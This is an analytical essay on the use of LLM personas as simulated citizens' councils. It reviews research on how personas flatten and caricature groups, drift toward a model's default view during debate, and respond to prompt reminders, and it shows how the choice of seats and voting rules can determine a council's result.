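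On nearly every measure, for nearly every identity, all four models gave less varied answers than people did. Answers from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 varied least and tended to cover only three of the five points on the scale. That count may be too low, because people rated their own answers, whereas GPT-3.5 rated the models' answers after seeing examples of a 1, a 3 and a 5, which may have steered it away from 2 and 4. The models' answers were also less varied on the three other measures, which don't depend on those ratings.

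In answers about being non-binary, the models repeatedly described the difficulty of having one's pronouns ignored. Real participants' answers varied more. One described using both "he" and "they", and another wrote about misconceptions over who counts as non-binary. If a council used such a model to represent non-binary people, its discussion would include a common complaint but leave out a disagreement within the group.

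Raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model's choice of words more random, did not solve the problem when the researchers tried it with GPT-4. The model's answers contained as many unusual words as human answers only at a temperature of 1.4 (the default is 1.0), when the text had become partly gibberish. Even then, they were less varied than human answers on the other three measures.

Newer models show the same weakness. *Expressing Social Emotions* (2026) compares the emotions that people and cultural personas report on a six-point scale. People generally used more of the scale than the personas did. The gap was widest for the American persona, although the models have presumably seen more American text than any other kind. In *The Chameleon's Limit*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 1,144 personas with 26 attributes each, and compared their answers to a 44-item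 personality questionnaire with those of 2,058 Americans. On seven models, the personas' answers formed clusters, while the human answers were spread more evenly. The eighth model's answers varied widely, but nearly all of them fell outside the range of the human answers.

The 26 attributes had little influence on some tasks. In 131 moral scenarios, a persona's political ideology explained at most 0.5 per cent of the variation in its answers on any model. When the personas introduced themselves, 89 per cent mentioned their gender and 86 per cent their country, but only 23 per cent mentioned their social class. A council can therefore have members assigned to different classes and still hardly mention class in its discussion. Most of the eight models were small, and Xiao and colleagues tested no GPT, Claude or Gemini model, so the largest systems may do better.

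Flattening also occurs between groups. *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* (2026) reports that personas for groups whose real answers differ substantially often give very similar answers. This is compatible with the finding that personas exaggerate group differences, as Pew's digital twins tended to do, because one persona can do both. For example, it can mention its heritage in every paragraph and still give the proposal the same rating as every other persona.

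### The explanation from training

The paper on the 16-identity experiment attributes both of its main findings to training. Most text on the internet doesn't state its author's race, age or disability, so a phrase such as "a blind person" appears largely in text about blind people, much of it written by people who can see. A model trained on this text learns sighted people's views of blind people along with blind people's own views, and the text seldom indicates which is which.

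They attribute flattening to the training objective, which rewards a model for giving a high probability to the word that actually comes next. In their view, a model trained this way will keep producing a few likely answers, however often someone samples it.

The training objective can't be the whole explanation, because a model scores best on it by matching the frequencies in the text. If 30 per cent of tenants' posts opposed the tram line, the best-scoring model would give opposition a 30 per cent chance. The later training that turns a raw model into a polite assistant may narrow the answers further, and the researchers suspect it in the case of the GPT models. Yet Wizard Vicuna Uncensored, whose makers removed moralising examples from its training data, also gave less varied answers than people. Xiao and colleagues couldn't separate the effects of the two training stages either, because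 raw models don't follow persona prompts reliably enough to test.

The researchers predict that both faults will persist as long as developers train models on the current kind of online text with the current kind of objective. But if later training causes much of the flattening, developers could reduce it sooner.

### Variety without identity labels

Some designers want personas only to surface arguments for people to examine, without treating the personas' votes as anyone's opinion. The 16-identity experiment found little reason to use demographic labels for this purpose.

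The researchers set three tasks, one of which was to list the harms of an imaginary app that rents out personalities. They compared demographic prompts with prompts based on political leaning, Myers-Briggs personality types, star signs and short random biographies ("i have a cat named george"). Each kind of prompt produced 99 answers. On each of the four models, at least one alternative produced at least as wide a range of answers as the demographic prompts. Random biographies produced the widest range on three of the models, but part of that apparent range came from biographical details repeated in the answers, such as the cat's name, which vary the text without adding a harm to the list.

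Demographic labels also caused a problem that the alternatives avoided. When asked to reply to a friend's post, GPT-4 began its comments with "Hey girl!" or "Oh, honey" if it was labelled a Black woman, and with "Hey buddy" if it was labelled a White man. The researchers object that this is essentialising because it presents a way of speaking as something that comes with race and gender. A council that only needs arguments can use interests, principles or occupations instead of demographic labels.

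### Measuring caricature

Cheng, Piccardi and Yang (2023), in *CoMPosT*, developed a way to measure caricature with a program. They start from a definition used in art theory, which says that a caricature must exaggerate its subject in ways that still single the subject out. They call this second requirement individuation. A portrait that distorts everything fails as a caricature because nobody can tell whom it shows.

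The method uses three sets of text: the persona's comments on a topic, comments on the same topic by an unspecified "person", and the persona's comments with no topic given. It measures individuation by training a simple classifier to tell the first set from the second. If the classifier is only 50 per cent accurate, it is no better than guessing, and the persona can't be a caricature.

To measure exaggeration, they find the words that separate the second set from the third and use them to draw a line between two poles, the topic and the persona. Every text gets a score for how far it leans towards the persona pole. The exaggeration of a set of comments is then

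(*s* − *t*) / (*p* − *t*)

where *s* is the average score of the persona's comments on the topic, *t* that of the unspecified person's comments, and *p* that of the persona's comments without a topic. A result of 0 means that the persona discusses the topic as anyone would. A result of 1 means that it might as well not have been given a topic. With invented scores of 0.1 for *t*, 0.5 for *p* and 0.2 for *s*, the exaggeration is 0.25.

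Cheng and colleagues applied this to the 2023 version of GPT-4, with 15 personas and 100 comments for each combination of persona and topic. In simulated online forums, the most exaggerated personas were non-binary, Black, Hispanic, Middle Eastern and conservative. In simulated interviews, the list was the same except that an 80-year-old replaced the Black persona. When asked to comment on computers and electronics, the non-binary persona wrote about identity and activism, while the persona with no specified identity wrote about computers.

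These scores are for a model that few councils would now use, but one pattern is still a useful hypothesis. Exaggeration was greatest on broad, uncontroversial topics such as health, and fell as the topic became more specific. If the pattern holds, a council on "the future of transport" would produce more caricature than one on whether the tram should stop outside the hospital.

Cheng and colleagues warn that text can pass their test and still contain stereotypes. The woman persona scored low, yet when given no topic it produced a delighted review of a vacuum cleaner. "Person" is not a neutral baseline either, because a model may default to a particular kind of person.

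### Racial markers in 1,512 personas

In a more recent audit, *A Tale of Two Identities*, Narayanan Venkit, Li and colleagues (2026) compared personas with what people write about themselves. They asked 126 Americans six open questions about their traits, values, skills, ambitions and daily lives, then had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek v2.5 answer the same questions as each participant. Each model answered four times per participant, using profiles that ranged from race alone to race, age, gender, occupation, nationality and relationship status. This produced 1,512 personas.

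The audit looked for words that one group used significantly more often than another, with White personas as the reference for the other groups. It also measured variety within each group as the average distance between the embeddings of two answers. The table lists some of the marked words, and the variety scores for personas whose prompts stated only race.

| Group | Marked words, personas | Marked words, people | Variety, personas | Variety, people |
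|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Atlanta, resilience, justice, jazz | skills, home, analytical, career | 1.39 | 1.88 |
| American Indian or Alaska Native | ancestor, land, elders, wisdom | learn, helping, business, festival | 1.10 | 1.91 |
| Asian | immigrant, expectations, San Francisco, kimchi | math, patient, anime, games | 1.11 | 1.86 |
| Hispanic | abuela (grandmother), salsa, roots, heritage | technical, science, god, design | 1.19 | 1.97 |
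| White | Midwest, hiking, town, honesty | husband, home, southern, children | 1.68 | 1.92 |

The people in every group were about equally varied, but the White personas came closer to the human level of variety than the other personas did. The variety scores are higher than the paper's formula allows, perhaps because the scale was doubled, so the comparisons are more reliable than the scores. A council with one seat for each group would therefore flatten its minorities most, even though such councils usually exist to let minorities be heard.

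The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models. A prompt that gives only a race leaves a model little else to write about, whereas the participants were asked to describe themselves with no mention of race. But Narayanan Venkit and colleagues also found racially coded words in the personas with full profiles. Across all groups, full profiles raised variety only from 1.62 to 1.71, compared with 1.91 for people.

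A single stereotypical word is weak evidence that a persona is a caricature. The real Asian participants used the words "anime" and "math", which a critic might well have called stereotypes if a persona had used them. Personas differ from real people in how many such markers they combine. Penn State's *Chatbots overemphasize sociodemographic stereotypes, researchers report*, the university's account of the audit, describes a persona of a 50-year-old African American woman that talked about gospel music, tough love, social justice and natural hair care. A real respondent might mention one or two of these, but generally not all of them. The people in the survey wrote more about work, parenting, volunteering and their health.

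The personas were also cheerful. An automatic rating of tone, from −1 to 1, averaged 0.81 for Hispanic personas and 0.48 for Hispanic participants. This makes caricature harder to catch, because a reviewer checking for insults will find only compliments such as "vibrant" and "resilient". In *The Impostor is Among Us* (2025), readers compared ten personas written by AI with ten written by specialists in human-computer interaction who had little practice writing personas. They rated the AI's personas clearer, more consistent and more informative, but also more positive and more stereotypical. A prompt author who picks the best-written persona may therefore pick the more stereotyped one.

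### Exaggeration as a way of following instructions

Some caricature results from following the prompt. An agent told to "represent the tenants" is being asked to contribute what tenants would raise and others would not. Tenants, like everyone else, want trams to be safe and punctual, but a tenant persona that talked only about punctuality would seem to waste its turn. The agent follows the instruction by talking about rent, and so overstates how much tenants think about it.

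People make a similar mistake when they judge groups. *Examining Alignment of Large Language Models through Representative Heuristics* (2025) applies the representativeness heuristic to the positions that models attribute to American political parties. People using this heuristic take a trait to be typical of a group when it is more common there than elsewhere, even if few members have it. For example, if 12 per cent of tenants and 2 per cent of homeowners belong to a rent campaign, they will see campaigning as typical of tenants, even though 88 per cent of tenants don't campaign. A stereotype of this kind contains what the paper calls a kernel of truth, so an argument that a persona bases on it will sound well informed.

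Xiao and colleagues provide some evidence that personas that follow their assigned traits more closely also tend to exaggerate them. Their personas had high, neutral or low levels of traits such as extraversion. On the models whose personas' scores followed the assigned levels most closely, the high and low personas differed by more than 6 standard deviations, and on one model by 13.7. If researchers sorted real people into thirds by their score on a trait, the top and bottom thirds would differ by only about 4, assuming a bell-shaped distribution. Psychologists call a difference of 2 huge, but that benchmark is too strict here because it comes from comparisons of ordinary groups, not groups chosen for their high or low scores.

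Human spokespeople exaggerate too. The chair of a tenants' association who talks about rent at a planning meeting may describe the members as more united than they are. But the members can find out what the chair said, and those who disagree can speak at the same meeting or elect someone else. A chair who expects this has a reason to admit that some tenants disagree. A persona has no members to hold it to account, and the people it is named after will usually never learn that it spoke.

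The prompt author can reduce the problem by deciding what the seat is for. "Make the strongest case that tenants could bring against this route" is openly a request for advocacy, while "Answer as this particular tenant would" is a request for a prediction. "Represent the tenants" mixes the two, and once the agent votes, nobody can tell whether the vote is advocacy or a prediction.

### Two groups to one

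Flattening can reverse a council's decision even if every seat votes with its group's majority. If three groups of equal size have one seat each, and 55, 55 and 10 per cent of their members support a policy, the council approves it by two votes to one, although only 40 per cent of the whole population supports it.

| Group | Support (%) | One seat, voting with the majority | Twenty seats, split like the group |
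|---|---|---|---|
| A | 55 | For | 11 for, 9 against |
| B | 55 | For | 11 for, 9 against |
| C | 10 | Against | 2 for, 18 against |
| Result | 40 | Passes, 2 to 1 | Fails, 24 to 36 |

Every persona in the third column represents its group's majority accurately. The error arises because each seat casts one whole vote, so a 55 per cent majority counts as much as the near-unanimity of group C.

This is an old problem of two-tier voting, in which groups decide first and their representatives then vote. *Probability calculations under the IAC hypothesis* (2012), a paper on voting paradoxes, calls it the referendum paradox. With three equal-sized groups and two options, it gives a 12.5 per cent probability that the option that wins in most groups loses the overall popular vote, if every possible vote total in each group is equally likely. Some institutions accept this risk on purpose, as a federation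 does when it gives each member state one vote. A council may do the same, but it can't then report the result as what most people want.

Giving each group several seats would correct the vote count if the personas differed in the same ways as the group's members, but a small council could still reach the wrong result by chance. With five real people drawn at random from each group, the council would wrongly pass the policy about 19 per cent of the time, and with 20 from each group, about 3 per cent.

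Adding seats to a council doesn't correct for flattened personas. If every persona from groups A and B votes for the policy and every persona from group C votes against it, five seats per group produce 10 votes to 5, and 100 seats per group produce 200 to 100. The policy can also pass when the flattening is only partial. If support in group C is 10 per cent, a large council passes the policy once personas from A and B support it more than 70 per cent of the time, only 15 points above the true figure for those groups. In tests by Xiao and colleagues, raising the number of personas from 50 to 1,100 hardly brought the models closer to the human spread of answers. Spreading the seats over several models may help, but in *Expressing Social Emotions* the models' answers correlated more strongly with each other (0.72) than with people's (0.47).

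The prompt author can also write the disagreement into the personas. A small pilot for *The Deliberative Deficit* gave each agent a different viewpoint, which raised the diversity of opinion before discussion from about 7.5 to 27.7 on the paper's measure, well above the human level of about 18.8. This shows that personas can disagree when prompted to, but not that they disagree in the right proportions. An author who assigns 11 supporters and 9 opponents to group A has to know beforehand that 55 per cent of the group are supporters.

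An author who does know it has a simpler remedy, which is to split each seat's vote in proportion to opinion within its group. *Jumping on the bandwagon and off the Titanic* (2024), an experiment on turnout in two-tier elections, compares this kind of proportional rule with winner-take-all voting. Under the proportional rule, one seat per group is enough for the vote. The three seats cast 0.55, 0.55 and 0.10 of a vote for the policy, which fails with 1.2 out of 3. The survey figures determine that result, and the personas contribute only arguments. Group A still needs at least two seats to cover the arguments, because the 45 per cent who oppose the policy may have reasons that neither the majority of their own group nor the opponents in group C would give.

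## What happens to assigned viewpoints when personas deliberate

A persona that starts with its group's opinion may not keep it. Between its opening statement and its vote, an agent reads the other members' messages and writes several replies, and either can change its answer. People also change their minds in discussion, so whether a change is a fault depends on its cause. If a tenant persona drops its objection to a tram line because the engineer persona has answered it, the discussion has contributed something that a poll could not. But a transcript can look like persuasion even when the persona would have dropped the objection without hearing from anyone.

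### Drift towards the default view

In *Systematic Biases in LLM Simulations of Debates*, Taubenfeld, Dover and colleagues (2024) had Republican and Democratic personas debate gun violence, racism, climate change and illegal immigration. A model wrote 40 life stories for each party, and every story included the persona's position on all four subjects. Some debates also included an agent whose only instruction was "You are an American", so its answers showed the model's default view. Before the debate and after each round, the agents rated the seriousness of the problem from 0 to 10, and the program kept these ratings out of the transcript.

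On average, the default agent held its position while the partisans moved towards it, with the largest shifts in the first round. The default view leaned Democratic on every subject except immigration, so the Republican personas moved a long way on the other three. The partisans drifted in the same direction without the default agent, even when two Republicans debated each other. Taubenfeld and colleagues contrast this with an experiment in England, in which Labour and Conservative supporters became more polarised after discussing policy with their own side.

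To test whether the drift came from the model, the researchers changed the model and kept the personas. They had a Republican persona answer 100 political questions 20 times each, and trained Mistral 7B, a small open model, on the 2,000 answers. They then repeated the debates with the agents' original life stories. All three agents, including the Democrat, now rated climate change as less serious than before and illegal immigration as more serious. Training on a Democrat's answers had the opposite effect. The outcome of a debate therefore depends on the model as well as the personas.

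The three models in this experiment are now old, and the agents rated themselves. *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate* (2025), which builds on the experiment, warns that self-assessment can amplify a model's internal biases. The experiment also doesn't show whether the agents would have drifted without interacting. When two Republican personas debated only each other, no Democrat could have persuaded them, but they could have influenced each other because each read the other's replies.

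### Korean personas before any discussion

Jang, Min and colleagues (2026) tested this on six newer models in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*. They first checked whether the personas' opinions matched the public's before any discussion, because a simulated public debate needs to start from the public's opinions.

The researchers used 640 synthetic Korean profiles, with equal numbers for every combination of sex, age group, education and region. Each profile also included an occupation, a household and a short life story. The personas chose between two positions on each of eight questions from national surveys, four about the environment and four about the low birth rate. The researchers switched off the models' reasoning.

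The share of personas choosing a position differed from the share of people by 23 to 31 percentage points on average, depending on the model. The average gap was 31 points for the main model, GPT-6 Sol. Nearly all of its personas, for example, preferred flexible work for parents to higher parental-leave pay, compared with 61 per cent of people. Pew's far more detailed digital twins had come within 12 points on a different set of questions.

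The life stories did not reduce GPT-6 Sol's average gap further. The gap was 41 points with no persona, 39 when the model was told it was a South Korean citizen, 30 when sex, age, education and region were added, and 31 with the full profile. Yet the additional details changed some answers drastically. When choosing which climate technology to promote, 76 per cent of the purely demographic personas preferred renewable energy to recycling, but only 12 per cent of the full personas did, compared with a real figure of 51 per cent.

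The personas also failed to reproduce the direction of differences between groups. In 110 comparisons, GPT-6 Sol's personas matched the direction in the human survey 49 times and reversed it 51 times, with ten ties. The other models' personas matched it 29 to 51 times. Personas had done much better on American questions about Trump and Iran, probably because a respondent's party predicts so much of the answer. Knowing that someone is a 50-year-old graduate helps a model less when the question is whether to subsidise childcare or improve the curriculum.

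The personas also severely flattened the differences between people. On three environmental questions from the original questionnaire, respondents picked a first and a second choice from eight or nine options. Two respondents of the same sex, age group, education and region picked the same pair 4 to 8 per cent of the time. Two GPT-6 Sol personas did so 46 to 47 per cent of the time.

The mismatch remained when Jang and colleagues varied the answer format, the randomness of the model's output and the weighting of the sample. It also appeared in English, where results from 256 American personas differed from Pew's by 33 points on average.

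### The sealed monologue

Each debate had six personas, three on each side of a question according to their own survey answers. In each of three rounds, every persona read the full transcript and spoke once. After each round, the personas answered the survey again in private. On GPT-6 Sol, seven of the eight questions had enough personas on both sides to hold these debates.

The transcripts look like good deliberation, in which the members persuaded each other. Two other models judged that 70 per cent of turns in the first round, and 94 per cent in the third, responded to a specific earlier point. Agents gave an average of 2.3 distinct reasons in their first turn and had given 4.1 by the end. Depending on the model, 41 to 50 per cent of the agents changed sides, and the initial even split became a clear majority on six of the seven questions.

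The sealed monologue tests that conclusion. It uses the same agents, question and number of turns, but each agent receives a transcript of only its own earlier turns. The researchers then count the six agents' votes as though they had shared a room. Every room started with three of its six GPT-6 Sol agents in favour of the first of the two positions, and the table gives the average number who favoured it at the end.

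| First position, and the alternative | Debate | Sealed monologue |
|---|---|---|
| Environmental protection over economic growth | 5.70 | 5.70 |
| Stronger penalties over voluntary efforts | 2.50 | 1.95 |
| Adapting to climate change over changing energy sources | 5.95 | 6.00 |
| Renewable energy over recycling technology | 1.50 | 1.45 |
| More childcare support over a better curriculum | 5.55 | 5.80 |
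| Tax benefits over cash support | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Easier housing loans over reserved housing | 5.70 | 5.55 |

The rooms moved to one side after the agents wrote arguments, and it made little difference whether the agents could read anyone else's. In five of the six models, the average difference between debate and monologue was less than half an agent per room. Chance alone doesn't explain the movement, because the rooms stayed close to three against three when the agents answered the survey again without having spoken, even though 16 per cent of GPT-6 Sol's answers changed.

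The starting positions didn't matter much either. On six of the seven questions, GPT-6 Sol's rooms ended in a similar place whether they had begun unanimous for one position, evenly split, or unanimous for the other. On GPT-6 Luna, rooms in which all six agents had initially favored a better curriculum ended with all six favoring more childcare support.

Debate can change individual rooms without changing the average, because one room may gain a supporter while another loses one. Jang and colleagues therefore compared the rooms individually. On GPT-6 Sol, a debate differed from its monologue by 0.32 agents more than two runs of the same monologue differed from each other. The effect was mostly on the question about penalties, where it reached 1.2 agents. This was also the only question on which the personas had been seriously divided in the survey. So hearing the others may matter most on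 divisive questions, which councils usually discuss, but one question is weak evidence for that.

The sealed-monologue control would have been useful in the ventilator experiment, where Zohny attributed the changed votes to the new members. The personas that sat on both panels would have received the same text each time, so any change in their votes would have been due to chance.

### A one-line reminder

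Jang and colleagues then added a line to each agent's prompt, in the first round only, that told it which side it supported, based on its own survey answer. In another version, the agent opened the debate by arguing for that side. The table shows the percentage of agents that had changed sides after three rounds.

| Model | No reminder | One-line reminder | Argued opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 48 | 0 | 0 |
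| GPT-6 Luna | 49 | 15 | 12 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 40 | 1 | 1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 | 44 | 9 | 3 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 46 | 11 | 13 |
| Qwen 3.8 Flash | 44 | 5 | 8 |

The reminder worked almost as well when the researchers assigned sides at random, with odds based on how people in the persona's demographic groups had answered. Between 1 and 27 per cent of these personas changed sides with the reminder, compared with about half without it. The reminder can therefore keep a persona to an opinion it would not have given unprompted.

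The reminder works through the agent's own speeches. In a separate run with GPT-6 Sol, every agent argued for its assigned side at the start and still held that position at the end. When the researchers hid an agent's own turns from it during the final survey, 47 per cent chose the other side. Hiding the turns of another member on the same side had no effect. An agent evidently takes its position largely from what it has already said. This may also explain the drift in debates without a reminder: if the first speech leans towards the model's default view, later answers will lean the same way. Jang and colleagues do not establish the mechanism. The agents may be keeping their answers consistent, persuading themselves as they write, or treating the reminder as an order.

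The transcripts don't show which kind of room produced them. Rooms in which no agent changed its position scored at least as well as the others on justification, respect and responsiveness, and lower only on concern for the common good. The sealed monologues, in which an agent talked only to itself, matched or beat the debates on each of these measures that applies to a monologue.

### The Shin-Kori panel

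A deliberative poll surveys a panel of citizens, gives them information and time to discuss it, and surveys them again. In 2017, one such panel in South Korea considered whether to resume construction of two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. Among panel members who took a side, 57.0 per cent initially wanted to resume construction. The figure was 59.3 per cent after presentations and study materials, and 59.2 per cent after three days of discussion.

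Jang and colleagues built 498 agents from the records of people who answered the first survey. They chose the records so that the respondents' opinions, sexes and ages matched the panel's. Each prompt gave the person's age, sex, province, occupation and party, but not their opinion on the reactors. The agents answered the survey, read a short summary of each side's case, answered again and debated in groups of six. The table shows the percentage in favour of resuming construction among those who took a side.

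| | First survey | After reading | After debate | After sealed monologue | After debate with reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real panel | 57.0 | 59.3 | 59.2 | – | – |
| GPT-6 Sol | 47.0 | 41.0 | 44.2 | 45.8 | 51.4 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 69.5 | 63.3 | 45.0 | 47.6 | 52.8 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 43.2 | 38.6 | 49.1 | 47.8 | 53.8 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 | 28.7 | 34.0 | 30.6 | 27.9 | 43.2 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 51.4 | 34.7 | 36.9 | 45.6 | 51.8 |
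| Qwen 3.8 Flash | 89.0 | 61.4 | 43.0 | 48.6 | 52.8 |

After the debate, all six models had a majority for halting construction, including three that had begun with a majority for resuming it. The monologues also produced a majority for halting on every model, and their results were within 9 points of the debates' results.

In the last column, the first-round prompt included a reminder of how each agent's real counterpart had answered the first survey. This produced a majority for resuming on every model except DeepSeek V4.1, but it is not a better simulation of the discussion. Between 30 and 49 per cent of the agents that received a reminder had chosen the other side after reading the summaries, and 88 to 100 per cent of those ended on the side given in the reminder, reproducing an answer that a person had given before the discussion began.

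Many people on the real panel made up their minds during discussion, even though the ratio between the camps stayed nearly the same. The undecided share fell from 35.8 to 3.3 per cent. As a share of the whole panel, support for resuming rose from about 37 to 57 per cent, and support for halting rose from about 28 to 39 per cent. A council that has only two options on its ballot can't represent this move from undecided to decided.

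In a further test, every agent read an argument against its current position, and only the label giving the argument's source varied. On GPT-6 Sol, 93 per cent of the agents switched sides when the argument was labelled as their own last statement, 75 per cent when it had no label, 34 per cent when it was labelled as an expert's, and 18 per cent when it was labelled as another participant's. On every model, agents switched less often when the argument was labelled as another participant's than when it had no label. A council usually labels each statement with the name of the member who made it, and this may by itself weaken the members' influence on each other.

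All six models correctly stated the real panel's recommendation when asked directly. To test whether recalling it affected the results, the researchers gave the plant a fictional name. No model came more than 2 points closer to the real panel, but the new name did change some results, including GPT-6 Luna's final support for resuming, which fell from 45.0 to 18.7 per cent.

The simulated session was much simpler than the real one, which had expert presentations, questions and moderators. More material might have shifted the agents' views differently. When two groups' real support differed by more than 5 points, the models usually identified the more supportive group, doing so in 17 to 21 of 21 comparisons.

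### The Deliberative Reason Index

Counting votes shows whether members changed sides but not whether they reasoned well together. People may leave a good discussion with the same preferences but a better understanding of why they disagree. The Deliberative Reason Index (DRI) is meant to measure how well a group reasons together. Before and after a discussion, participants rate 20 to 40 statements about the issue, called considerations, and rank a shorter list of policies. The index is high when participants agree with each other on the policies to the same degree as they agree on the considerations.

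For every pair of participants, the researcher calculates two correlations, each running from −1 (opposite orderings) to 1 (identical orderings). One compares the pair's ratings of the considerations and the other their rankings of the policies. In the version that *The Deliberative Deficit* uses, the index is

DRI = 1 − (2 / *n*) × Σ |*c* − *p*|

where *c* is a pair's correlation on considerations, *p* its correlation on policies, and *n* the number of pairs. The sum runs over all pairs. Two people form a single pair, so their index is 1 − 2|*c* − *p*|. Suppose that two residents rate statements about rents, noise and travel times, then rank five routes for a tram:

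| The two residents | *c* | *p* | DRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agree on the considerations and the routes | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Disagree on both | −0.6 | −0.5 | 0.8 |
| Agree on the routes but not on the considerations | 0.1 | 0.9 | −0.6 |

The residents in the second row score as high as those in the first because their disagreement over routes reflects their disagreement over what matters. The residents in the third row would vote together, but their shared choice doesn't follow from a shared view of the issue, so agreement alone doesn't raise the score. The paper gives the index's range as −1 to 1, although the formula yields values below −1 when the average gap between *c* and *p* exceeds 1. Software for calculating the index, documented on R-universe, offers both an original and an adjusted formula, so scores from different studies may not be comparable.

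*How Deliberation Happens* (Niemeyer, Veri and colleagues, 2023) measured the index in 19 forums, most of them of ordinary citizens, and found that it rose in 16. In a citizens' jury on a road through the Daintree rainforest in Queensland, it rose from −0.07 to 0.49. The jurors had agreed on many of the considerations beforehand, but misleading claims from both camps had kept that agreement from showing in their preferences. In a study in Uppsala, the index rose substantially in two groups that deliberated but not in a control group that only answered the survey twice.

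### Agents on the topics of citizens' assemblies

*The Deliberative Deficit* applies the index to 1,980 runs, each with five agents and one of 12 topics that real citizens' assemblies had discussed. The runs cover 11 model configurations. Two mix models from different developers, and the others include versions of GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. In a third of the runs, the agents answered the survey twice without discussion. In another third, they held two rounds of discussion with a brief instruction to deliberate. In the rest, the prompt also asked for respect, reasons and attention to the common good, and warned against premature consensus.

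The agents were about as polite as people and about as good at giving reasons. They scored 2.94 out of 4 on an automatic measure of discussion quality, compared with 2.98 for participants in a European deliberative poll. But with the detailed instructions, discussion raised the agents' DRI by only about 0.03, with a confidence interval that includes zero, while the human assemblies gained about 0.10. The agents' largest gain, about 0.24, was on replacing a bridge in Fremantle. The effect was negative on Swiss health-care reform and on begging in Uppsala. This fits the paper's view that agents deliberate better on practical local questions than on conflicts of value, though with 12 topics the pattern is only suggestive.

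The study also measures diversity as the average distance between two members' complete sets of survey answers. The human groups started at 18.8 and fell to 17.6, so their views converged a little. The agents started at about 6.5, roughly a third of the human level, and rose slightly to between 6.8 and 6.9.

These agents had no personas, the five in a group usually shared a model and a prompt, and the researcher had set the model's randomness to zero. Low diversity at the start was therefore to be expected, and it is weak evidence about a council with assigned viewpoints. The mixed groups, which used models from several developers, are more informative. They started at only about 9.5, far below the variety of a human assembly.

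#### The persona pilot

A pilot of 60 runs, on three topics and two models, tested whether assigned viewpoints would help. The personas were built from clusters of similar survey answers. They raised initial diversity to 27.7, well above the human level, but the reasoning did not improve. The index changed by −0.058, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

In the human assemblies, both halves of the index rose, agreement on considerations by 0.077 and agreement on policies by 0.104. Among the personas, agreement on considerations rose by 0.066, but agreement on policies did not change.

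The figures show only that one kind of agreement grew and the other did not. *The Deliberative Deficit* interprets this as the agents adjusting their considerations to match their policy preferences, but that adjustment should have narrowed the gap between the two correlations and raised the index.

The pilot is small, and two features of its design make the result harder to interpret. On energy policy, the five clusters had 1, 2, 2, 10 and 14 members but one seat each, so one person's outlook counted as much as that of 14 people. This probably helps explain why the personas were more diverse than the assemblies. The persona prompt also told agents to "adopt this viewpoint consistently", and the second survey showed them their earlier answers. In the Korean experiments, a much weaker reminder was enough to stop most agents from changing sides. The personas' fixed policy preferences may therefore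 reflect the instructions rather than an inability to deliberate.

### Consensus and deadlock by prompt format

GPT-6 Sol's evenly split rooms deliberated on whether to put the environment before economic growth. They stayed at three against three when the prompt included a one-line reminder, but became unanimous for the environment when it didn't. A council that decides by majority would therefore reach no decision with the reminder and adopt the environmental position without it.

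Neither result shows what the groups behind the personas would do. A unanimous vote may mean only that the personas drifted to the model's default view, and a deadlock may mean only that the prompt held them to their starting positions. There is also no neutral format, because leaving the reminder out gives the model more influence over the result, and including it gives more to whoever assigned the positions. To choose between them, a designer would need to know how readily real members of these groups change their minds on the question. The Shin-Kori panel supplied that information for one decision about two reactors, but no comparable information exists for a council on a new proposal.

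A designer can still find out how much a particular result depends on the format. The program can record a private vote before the discussion, run the council with and without a reminder, and run a sealed monologue of the same agents. If the sealed version reaches the same decision, that decision should not be credited to the exchange of views. If the reminder reverses the decision, the result is not stable. The attribution test suggests also removing the speakers' names to see whether the votes change.

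The choice is easier when the council is only meant to bring out arguments, because then nobody needs the votes. In the Korean experiments, 86 per cent of agents gave reasons for both sides in rooms where no agent changed its mind, compared with 61 per cent in rooms where agents did. So a reminder that makes the votes uninformative can still help keep both cases in the discussion.

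## How the prompt author's picture of society becomes the electorate

The prompt author creates an AI council's voters by writing the seat list, and the same text describes each voter's outlook. In an ordinary election, officials list voters who already exist and don't record what each one cares about. The prompt author, however, decides who votes and, through the wording, largely how they vote. The rest depends on the model, as the voters' drift towards its default view shows.

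The prompt author's choice of seats can by itself determine a council's decision, even if every persona votes as most of its group would.

### Which divisions count

Suppose that a town has 100 residents, and 52 of them support a plan to build housing. The residents differ by tenure (whether they own or rent their homes) and by age:

| Group | Residents | Supporters | Support (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
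| Owners | 60 | 18 | 30 |
| Renters | 40 | 34 | 85 |
| Young | 30 | 24 | 80 |
| Middle-aged | 40 | 18 | 45 |
| Old | 30 | 10 | 33 |

An author who sees housing as a dispute between owners and renters gives one seat to each. The owner votes against the plan and the renter votes for it, so the council ties. An author who sees a dispute between generations gives one seat each to young, middle-aged and old residents. The plan then fails by two votes to one, because most middle-aged and old residents oppose it. Both authors have a reasonable picture of the town and describe its groups correctly, but neither council's vote reflects the majority view among residents.

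| Seat list | For | Against | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 residents | 52 | 48 | Passes |
| Owners, renters | 1 | 1 | Tie |
| Young, middle-aged, old | 1 | 2 | Fails |
| Owners, private renters, social renters | 2 | 1 | Passes |
| Owners and renters, weighted by population | 40 | 60 | Fails |

A better voting rule would not remove this dependence on the author's categories. Mori (2026), in *The Impossibility of a Gerrymander-Proof Representative Democracy*, studies rules that combine the preferences within each group into one ranking, then combine the groups' rankings, weighting each group by its size. Mori looks for a rule that gives the same result however an author groups the voters, follows any preference that everyone shares, treats all voters alike and treats all options alike. Mori proves that no such rule exists for four or more options, assuming an unlimited supply of possible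 voters. With two options, the only such rule adopts an option if everyone prefers it and otherwise declares a tie. Because the town's residents disagree about the housing plan, this rule would always produce a tie.

The theorem applies because each group passes on a single ranking. If each seat were weighted by its group's population and split its vote in proportion to opinion within the group, the plan would get 52 votes under either division. But that remedy again depends on survey figures that already determine the result.

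### Which groups get a seat

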